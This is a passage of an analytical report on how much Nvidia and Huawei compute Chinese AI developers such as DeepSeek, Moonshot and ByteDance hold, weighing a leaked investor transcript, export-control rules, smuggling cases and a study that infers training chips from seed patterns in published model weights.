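
In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report from 16 April 2025, the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips whose export to China was "currently restricted". The committee was repeating what others had reported about the number of chips, so it adds little to the evidence from SemiAnalysis. Nvidia had disclosed a day earlier that the H20 now needed a licence, so even H20s bought lawfully in 2024 were "currently restricted" by the day of the report. The phrase therefore does not show that DeepSeek or its suppliers broke any rule at the time of purchase.

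Nvidia consistently denied the more serious allegation. In January 2025 it said DeepSeek's work used computing power in a way that fully complied with export controls. After the committee's report, it said it followed the US government's directions to the letter. In June, when a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia knows its direct customers well, but it knows less about what resellers do, and it had strong commercial reasons to prefer this answer. Its reply also covered only the chips DeepSeek had used, and did not address what else DeepSeek might own.

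DeepSeek published no chip inventory in response. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes a 2024 interview, given before the controversy, in which Liang said that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. His remark shows that he felt short of chips but not how many he had, since the heads of American labs with several hundred thousand chips also complain of shortages.

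### Fitting the run inside the stock

The 2,048 H800s in the V3 cluster would be about 4% of a stock of 50,000 chips, and about a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek. Over a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and the whole V3 run would use 0.6% of that.

This is normal. Patel and colleagues point out that all the big labs own many more chips than they commit to any one training run, and High-Flyer also used DeepSeek's chips for trading. They call the $6 million figure "wrong", which goes too far if they mean what DeepSeek wrote. But they are right that it is wrong as the full cost of producing V3, which is how most people read it.

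The published run is equally compatible with a stock much smaller than 50,000. Another disclosure, which got less attention, gives a rough minimum. According to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 in which a day's traffic brought in $562,027 at a profit margin of 545%. The revenue was theoretical, because DeepSeek calculated it as though every user had paid full price, but together with the margin it implies a daily cost of about $87,000. At DeepSeek's usual $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for about 1,800 H800s running all day. DeepSeek gave the peak as 278 servers with eight chips each, or 2,224 H800s.

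DeepSeek's own publications account for about 2,200 H800s in use at one time, plus the older A100 cluster. If all 10,000 A100s were still running, the total would be around 5,400 H100-equivalents. That is a minimum, because the company was surely also training new models while serving users. The rest of the supposed stock, including all the H100s, depends on outside estimates.

### The leaked investor meeting

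In May 2026 Liang spoke to prospective investors for almost four hours in a closed meeting. A purported transcript began circulating in the Chinese technology industry on the night of 22 July and spread across Chinese social media within days. It appears to contain the only figure for DeepSeek's total compute stock that anyone has attributed to the company's management.

*梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), excerpts from a financing meeting published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-equivalents" of computing power, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He also says that DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. The 50,000 GB300s would have at least six times the total arithmetic speed of the stock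 he claims. In a longer version of the transcript, he adds that many machines may not have arrived yet and that DeepSeek's purchases over the following months will be nearly all Nvidia.

ChinaTalk, reading the same leak, reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it had sold to the larger internet companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of an H100, so the allocation would equal about 8,000 H100s. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports that Liang equated the 16,000 chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and judges the ratio broadly reasonable. Cunningham's own estimate is that 4.5 to 5.1 Huawei 950-series chips match one Blackwell chip, so 16,000 would replace between 3,100 and 3,600. These calculations make the claim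 coherent, but they don't show that Liang made it or that the chips exist. The allocation is also a promise of future supply. According to the excerpts from 凤凰网科技, Liang said the large Ascend 950 systems were due in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so DeepSeek probably did not have most of these chips in May.

According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that the bigger companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". This is his most legally significant remark and his vaguest, as he did not say which chips, how many, or which rules he meant. The natural reading is that he meant US export controls, since companies like Alibaba and Tencent have more business abroad to lose if Washington punishes them. But he may have meant Chinese policy, because officials in China were also discouraging purchases of foreign chips that spring and can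 supervise large companies more easily. Nothing in the remark links it to the American allegation, made three months before the meeting, that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia.

If most of the 20,000 H-equivalents arrived between about March and May 2026 and were Nvidia chips, they were probably not H200s sold under the new US licences, because Nvidia had reportedly delivered none to the approved Chinese buyers by May. H20s were legal, but it would take over 130,000 of them to match 20,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. DeepSeek could have bought second-hand chips already in China, gone through resellers, or counted machines it did not own, but the transcript does not show which.

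### Who has confirmed the transcript

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the document is authentic. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek did not officially confirm it. In a report carried by The Business Times, *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral*, Bloomberg said it had not verified the document and had received no immediate response from the company.

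That report does contain some indirect support. DeepSeek had closed its first funding round in June, raising about $7 billion, and was negotiating a second of at least 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). Days after the leak, it told some prospective investors that it was pausing the deal. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said this was partly because online reports about Liang's comments at the earlier meeting had frustrated him. Reuters could not immediately verify even the suspension (*DeepSeek tells prospective investors of funding pause*, 2026).

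If Bloomberg's sources are right, the meeting took place and Liang was unhappy that people were discussing what he had said there. It would be strange to suspend a deal worth more than a billion dollars over a complete invention, although an inaccurate transcript could be just as infuriating as an accurate one. So it seems more likely than not that the document reflects a real conversation, but individual numbers in it may be wrong. The text reads like speech-recognition output, with wrong characters and broken sentences, and Liang was talking loosely. In a single passage of the excerpts, he puts China's lag behind the United States at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years.

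He was also asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress how few he had and how much he could do with more. That could have led him to understate the stock, but lying to investors about a company's main asset would be a serious risk for a founder preparing a public offering.

Late in the long version of the transcript, the host reminds the investors that Liang has shared sensitive information and asks them not to pass on figures such as the number of cards. If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek wanted its chip count kept private even though it had published the GPU-hours for its best-known model. The host does not say whether the concern was Washington, Beijing or competitors.

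### Comparing the leak with the SemiAnalysis estimate

Converting the SemiAnalysis estimate into H100-equivalents produces a number that looks rather like Liang's, mainly because the H20s count for so little.

| Chips attributed to DeepSeek in January 2025 | Number | H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
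| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 (by subtraction) | 30,000 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 | 56,000 |

The figures from an American research firm and DeepSeek's founder do not independently establish a stock of 20,000 to 25,000, and the last column gives one reason. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, and it often limits how fast a model can answer users. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second and the H100 at about 3.35, so by this measure an H20 is worth slightly more than an H100. The same 50,000 chips are equivalent to 24,500 or 56,000 H100s, depending on what they are used for.

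Liang did not say which measure he meant, or which Nvidia H-series chip he was using as the standard. It would make little difference whether he meant the H100, H800 or H200. But if he meant the H20, the main Nvidia chip on legal sale in China for much of 2024 and 2025, then 20,000 H-equivalents would be only 3,000 H100-equivalents. That reading is less likely, because someone explaining a shortage to investors would probably choose a chip they had heard of, but it can't be ruled out. It is also unclear whether he included Huawei chips that had already arrived, or the chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer.

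A bigger problem is that SemiAnalysis was describing January 2025, while Liang was speaking 16 months later. If most of his 20,000 had arrived in the month or two before the meeting, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the start of 2026. Taken literally, and measured by arithmetic speed, that is well under half of what SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had a year earlier. The leak is therefore some evidence against SemiAnalysis's estimate, even though the two seem to match.

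There are several ways to reconcile them. DeepSeek may never have received many of the H20s it had on order, because of the April 2025 licence requirement. That alone would not explain the difference, because the H800s and H100s total 20,000. Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips or older machines that DeepSeek no longer used for research. SemiAnalysis may have been wrong about the H100s, as Nvidia's account implies, in which case the remaining 10,000 H800s would be close to what Liang described. Or the transcript may misstate what he said about which chips had arrived and when. DeepSeek could clear this up by publishing a dated list of its chips, but so far it has not.

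## Chips bought and rented through intermediaries

Chinese developers rent much of their computing power from other companies, which record the chip purchases in their own accounts. Even a dated list of DeepSeek's own chips would leave out any that it rents. Some chips in China also never appeared in Nvidia's sales to China, because the original buyer was in another country. A developer's known purchases may therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power it can use.

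### Four routes and their legal position

| Route | Owner of the chips | Usual location | Position under US export controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | The developer | China | Legal with a licence for the H20 and H200, though Nvidia has stopped shipping them; no US approval for Blackwell |
| Renting abroad | A foreign cloud company | Often Southeast Asia | Licence needed above the equivalent of about 750 H100s |
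| Renting from another Chinese company | That company | China | Depends mainly on how the owner got the chips |
| Smuggling | The developer or a Chinese cloud company | China | Illegal |

A licensed purchase leaves the best record, since Nvidia, BIS and Chinese customs officials should all know about it.

The law on renting abroad is the least settled. Under the November 2026 rule, the companies that supply the chips or run the data centre must get a licence, not the Chinese customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access through an intermediary, and that it can apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator later rents them to a Chinese company. Lawyers dispute BIS's claim that earlier rentals were already violations, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*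 (2026) calls "contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control such rentals.

When one Chinese company rents chips from another inside China, the main legal question is how the owner obtained them. The owner may have bought H800s lawfully, but any Blackwells almost certainly came from a supplier who broke US export rules. Those rules also forbid anyone to use goods they know were exported illegally, so the customer's legal position may depend on what it knew about how the owner got the chips.

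Smuggling chips into China breaks US law, but the countries they pass through apply their own laws. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced US chips since July 2025. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but prosecutes fraud, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell allegations

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, six people familiar with the matter said that Nvidia or its partners had first installed the chips legally in data centres in Southeast Asia, and that dealers later moved them into China. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such a scheme but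 followed up every report of smuggling. It also called the idea "far-fetched", as Mahadik notes. Nvidia is well placed to know what it delivered to a data centre, but it may not know where the servers went afterwards.

The unnamed US official who told Reuters on 23 February 2026 about Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. The statement therefore supports The Information's account of the hardware but not of the smuggling. Nvidia declined to comment this time. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised US export controls in general terms but did not address the claim, according to The Straits Times.

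The two reports may not be independent, since the official may have drawn on the same people as The Information, or even on its article. But the US government also has intelligence sources that it would not describe to a reporter, so its refusal to explain doesn't mean it lacked evidence. Liang's alleged remark about "noncompliant chips" also supports the claim, if the transcript is genuine. Together these make it fairly likely that DeepSeek had some access to Blackwells, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many, and none comes with documents that outsiders can check.

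### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that it had probably used them to train its models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The White House does not appear to have published its evidence. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an American model, and threatened sanctions.

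If Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers by buying them without a US licence, the sale broke US rules wherever the servers were, because Moonshot has its headquarters in China. If it instead "accessed" them by renting them in Thailand, many companies at the time would have considered that legal. Some officials had suspected for months that suppliers were selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to 段, in *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*, Nvidia had denied that the rules left such a loophole and said it had always acted as though none existed.

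The following week, The Information gave a different account. Its sources said Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwell chips owned by two Chinese companies, in those companies' data centres. Neither company had enough chips for the whole job, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across several sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

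This does not quite match what Kratsios said. GB300s normally come in racks of 72, while an eight-chip Blackwell server usually contains B200s or B300s. Moonshot could have used both, or one account could be wrong about the hardware. Researchers who examined K3's published weights in November offered a way to test this. If The Information is right, though, Moonshot may not have owned any of the chips that trained its best-known model, in which case even a complete and honest inventory of its property would not have included them.

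### What a guilty plea establishes

The evidence is much better for smuggling cases that have reached court. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and received more than $50 million that originated in China. At around $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips.

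This case is much easier to evaluate than the reports about DeepSeek because the court documents identify the defendants, the chip models, the dates and a minimum value. Hsu also admitted the offences, and a US judge may accept a guilty plea only after finding that the facts support it. Readers usually can't tell how anonymous sources got their information or what those sources would lose by being wrong, though they may well be telling the truth.

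The case is still weaker evidence about Chinese AI than the $160 million suggests. The total includes attempted exports, and US authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash during the investigation, so some of the hardware probably never reached China. The department mentioned an AI company in China but did not name it or link the chips to a particular model in its announcement. The chips were Hoppers, so the plea cannot confirm the claims about Blackwells. The law was also about to change, because President Trump announced his decision on H200 sales the same day.

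By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. In a case unrelated to Megaspeed, prosecutors in Singapore allege that two companies bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware between May 2024 and February 2025, and they have brought 41 charges against a Chinese citizen who held senior posts at both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

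### What has been established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company whose assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect that some of the chips it bought went to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in a joint statement in November 2026 but announced no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

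A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any chips had been diverted. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

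Malaysia is checking whether chips left the country. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents data centre space there and can import AI chips without a permit. The trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix permission to re-export any, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed*. Malaysia did not require such permission in 2024, but any restricted chips Speedmatrix sent abroad after July 2025 would have left illegally. The lack of a permit does not show whether it sent any. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. Singapore is also investigating, but only whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

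Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules. In November it hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, but did not say how many chips it had or which models. By early December no government had publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

On 28 November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). If the report is right, it is evidence that Blackwells reached the mainland, but Huang's link to the site does not show that Megaspeed supplied them.

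Company records don't make clear who was in charge either. Khaleej Times cites media reports that Huang's eight months as managing director ended in late 2023, but the US agencies describe her as chief executive in June 2025. On paper, a Singapore holding company called Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, and the two have the same listed officers. Some of the chips went to the Malaysian subsidiary and are housed in data centres that other companies own. An investigator with all these documents would still need customer records to find out who was using the chips.

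### ByteDance's Malaysian cluster

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is a clearer example because nobody alleges that the chips will leave Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 500 racks of GB200s there, or roughly 36,000 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, they would provide the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, four and a half times the total that the leaked transcript attributes to DeepSeek.

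Aolani Cloud, founded in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, would own and run the Blackwell cluster that ByteDance would use in Malaysia, and the server maker Aivres would supply the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani had been renting H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. It told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them. Nvidia said the export rules allow such clouds outside controlled countries "by design", as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports.

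That was a reasonable reading of the rules at the time. The planned cluster is about 120 times the limit BIS set in November, so Aolani now needs a licence to provide it, unless the work falls under the exemption for recommender systems. ByteDance runs very large recommender systems, but the Journal's sources said it wanted the chips for AI research and development and for its customers outside China.

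Aolani publishes a chip count, but it doesn't show how many of the chips are for ByteDance. In September 2026 the company said it would install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). That leaves about 26,000 other chips, fewer than the 36,000 in the reported plan for ByteDance. The plan may have shrunk, or some of the new chips may be for ByteDance, but an outsider can't tell which because the announcement names no customers.

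### What outsiders can count

Customs data would show Aolani's servers entering Malaysia, and perhaps their value, but not that ByteDance was using them. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures should make it easier to count the chips in Malaysia and notice if many disappear, but they would not identify the users unless the government also asks for customer lists.

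Import figures can help check smuggling estimates. According to Mahadik, Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025, and counts more than 275,000 Nvidia AI chips imported by Malaysia in the same years. If both numbers are right, Malaysia could account for only about a seventh of the smuggled chips, even if every chip it imported went on to China. The rest could have come through other countries, but such a large estimate of covert trade needs more support than a second-hand citation.

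Nvidia's revenue by country is just as easy to misread, because a customer's billing address may not be where the chips are shipped. The share of revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% after the US introduced its controls, and Nvidia stopped disclosing the figure in July 2025, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia explained in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that many customers use Singapore only for invoicing, and that under 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

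Sales booked to China are more informative, though they still don't give a chip count. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter to October 2026. At rough prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $27,000 for an H200, that sum could buy 200,000 H20s, equivalent to 30,000 H100s, or about 89,000 H200s, equivalent to about 89,000 H100s. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

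Press leaks are often the only public source that connects chips to the company using them. Without the Journal's sources, Aolani's cluster would look like any other data centre in Malaysia. But reporters tend to pursue famous companies, and their sources may be competitors, officials who want tighter controls, or people who know about only one building. Leaks are good evidence that an arrangement exists, especially when the companies comment on it without denying it, as Aolani and Nvidia did. A national total based on leaks would be unreliable, because nobody knows how many similar arrangements have not leaked.

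Chinese officials have better tools, since they can question companies directly, as they did about demand for the H200, and can presumably find out how much electricity a data centre uses. But counting the chips that Chinese companies own would miss those they rent in Malaysia, while counting the chips they can use would double-count any that one Chinese company rents to another. Companies may also be reluctant to report foreign chips to officials who have discouraged them from buying any. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret in China that many leading companies have Blackwells or access to them, so the authorities probably know about the chips but may not know how many there are. The US government may soon be able to get better figures than the Chinese government for chips abroad, because BIS now expects exporters to keep records of whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese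 owners.

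## Identifying training chips from published model weights

Records of chip sales and imports rarely connect a chip to a particular model. Developers could disclose which chips they used, but many don't. The model-sharing site Hugging Face examined its 4,000 most downloaded models and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them (*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*).

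On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small research group called Unemployment Labs, published a way to recover some of this information from the models. His report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, presents evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group (a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba) used Blackwell chips to create six recent models. US officials and journalists had already alleged this about DeepSeek and Moonshot, but without technical evidence that outsiders could check.

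### How a chip leaves a trace

Every weight in a model needs a starting value before training begins. Developers take these values from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a chosen number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Setting the initial weights is one of the main uses of such generators in AI software, according to *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (Antunes, 2025). PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, uses a generator called Philox on GPUs.

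A GPU divides this work among many parallel threads, each of which produces its own stretch of random numbers. The number of threads determines where the numbers end up. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats a simplified example from DePue. With 48 workers, the first worker's three numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same three numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81.

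PyTorch sets the number of threads based on how many processor cores (which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors) the chip has. For large blocks of weights, it runs 2,048 threads per core on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The last column shows how far apart one thread's successive numbers should therefore be.

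| Chips | Cores | Threads, and spacing between one thread's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some unchanged. A language model has a table with a row of weights for each token it can read. Some of these tokens usually never appear in the training text, and their rows can keep their exact starting values. Other weights change but often keep some statistical resemblance to their starting values. Teaching slides from the USC INK Lab cite a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues for the observation that the direction of a model's weights changes little during training.

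### Searching for the seed

DePue did not know which seeds the developers had used, so his software searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout. For each one, it generated the starting values that would have resulted and compared them with the published weights. When a combination stood out, he tested it on weights he had held back from the search.

This works only if the developer's seed is among those tried. PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, so a developer who picked a long random seed would probably escape a search of this size. Such a seed may not protect them forever, because *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks on Philox that need little computation.

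With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will look right by chance. DePue measures how far each match is from the result expected by chance, in standard deviations, or sigma. The correlation between two lists of *n* unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n*, which is one sigma. For ten million weights, one sigma is about 0.0003, so a correlation of only 0.02 would be 63 sigma. Even a weak correlation can be overwhelming evidence if it is measured across enough weights.

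DePue calculates that the best accidental match among six trillion would reach about 8 sigma, a slightly cautious figure, since the normal distribution gives a little over 7. The strongest result for each of the six models lies between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report reaches 20. These results are too strong for chance to be a plausible explanation, but they don't rule out the possibility that other hardware produces the same layout.

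### Which models match Blackwell

All four developers had earlier models that match Hopper. The table's last column gives DePue's estimate of how many Blackwell GPUs each training run used, with his full range in brackets.

| Model | Released | Matching chips | Developer's previous model, matching Hopper | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
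| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |
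| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | no separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the six models probably represent five training runs. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, consists mostly of the older Hopper-era weights, but one small part matches the B200 or B300. Mahadik writes that most of the models came from a mix of the two chip generations, but K2.7-Code is the only mixed case among DePue's main findings.

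The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, and he found no Nvidia fingerprint in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The Hopper results don't show that those five companies lack Blackwells. A company may keep building on weights it created a year earlier, as Moonshot did with K2.7-Code, and its models will then still match the old hardware after it acquires newer chips.

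Unemployment Labs also records which developers named their chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot both disclosed H800s for their Hopper-era models, but the report lists no disclosure for any of the six Blackwell models. Two companies are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if developers were willing to name a chip that Chinese buyers could once get legally, but not one that was never legally available to them.

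### Tests against known hardware

The clearest test compares two generations of DeepSeek's models. DePue recovered the same seed from V3 and V4-Flash, so he could run standard PyTorch with that seed on physical chips and see which chip reproduced which model's starting values. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving starting values. A B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows he selected from V4-Flash. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report on the study, says that 16 of the other 24 rows were strongly correlated and that training had partly altered the remaining 8. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one destroyed the match.

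DePue also rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 of the preserved Kimi K3 rows he tested. He reports no such hardware tests for the other four models, whose results are based on simulated layouts.

He then checked the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and the results matched every time. For example, he found the 152-core pattern in Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in 20. The bit-for-bit matches are better evidence, because it is hard to see how the wrong hardware layout could produce them.

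One other chip, AMD's MI300X, can produce the Blackwell patterns. It has 304 compute units, and DePue got these patterns when he ran one with only 148 or 152 units active. He could still tell the two makes apart for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips do some of the arithmetic slightly differently. Among the model's preserved values, 377 would have differed between the two makes. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

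DePue could not make the same distinction for the other five models. He considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. The setup is a bit less odd for the models with the 152-core pattern, since 152 is half of 304 and splitting a chip evenly in two would presumably produce it. But all four developers used Nvidia chips for their previous models, and nothing else suggests that they switched to AMD. The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so even if the developers did use AMD chips, they had access to controlled hardware.

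### Estimating the size of a cluster

The fingerprint shows which type of chip was used but not how many. To estimate the number, DePue calculates training compute with the usual rule of thumb and divides it by the compute one chip could provide during the run at 35% utilisation. He assumes that the V4-Flash run took six to eight weeks and the others took two to three months.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because DeepSeek published the inputs. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 running at 35% of its peak does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the run needs about 2.64 million GPU-hours. Finishing in six to eight weeks would take between 1,960 and 2,620 chips. DePue gives 2,000 to 2,500, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

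DeepSeek's own figures imply that V3's chips ran at about 35% of their peak for about eight weeks, so any estimate that assumes 35% and a similar duration will be roughly right for V3. The agreement therefore shows that the arithmetic works, but not whether the Blackwell runs achieved 35% or how long they lasted.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA, so each training token takes 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, FLOP. A GB200 running at 35% of its peak does about 3.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a trillion tokens take roughly 93,000 GPU-hours. A 75-day run would therefore need about 52 chips per trillion tokens. Under these assumptions, DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips corresponds to 39 to 48 trillion tokens, around three times as many as V3 used.

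The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Halving either the utilisation or the length of the run doubles the number of chips. DePue's full range for V4-Pro, from 750 to 6,000 chips, spans a factor of eight. Kasanmascheff notes that The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwells. That fits the estimate well, as would almost any number in the low thousands.

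The best estimate for V4-Pro is equivalent to 5,000 to 6,250 H100s. That is more than half the stock that the leaked transcript implies DeepSeek had at the start of 2026. The company could have committed that many of its own chips to V4-Pro, or rented some that Liang did not count.

News reports give different estimates. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* gives about 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of about 12,000 for the five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. The reports probably drew on another version of the study, since The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions a revision on 12 November. It also says the researchers are not confident in their GPU counts.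 An estimate that can change by a third or more between versions can show that a run needed a data centre rather than a few servers, but little more.

This uncertainty carries over to the cost estimates. Unemployment Labs assumes about $70,000 per GPU, based on the reported price of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. At that price, the 2,000 to 3,000 chips for Kimi K3 would cost between $140 million and $210 million.

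### What a match leaves open

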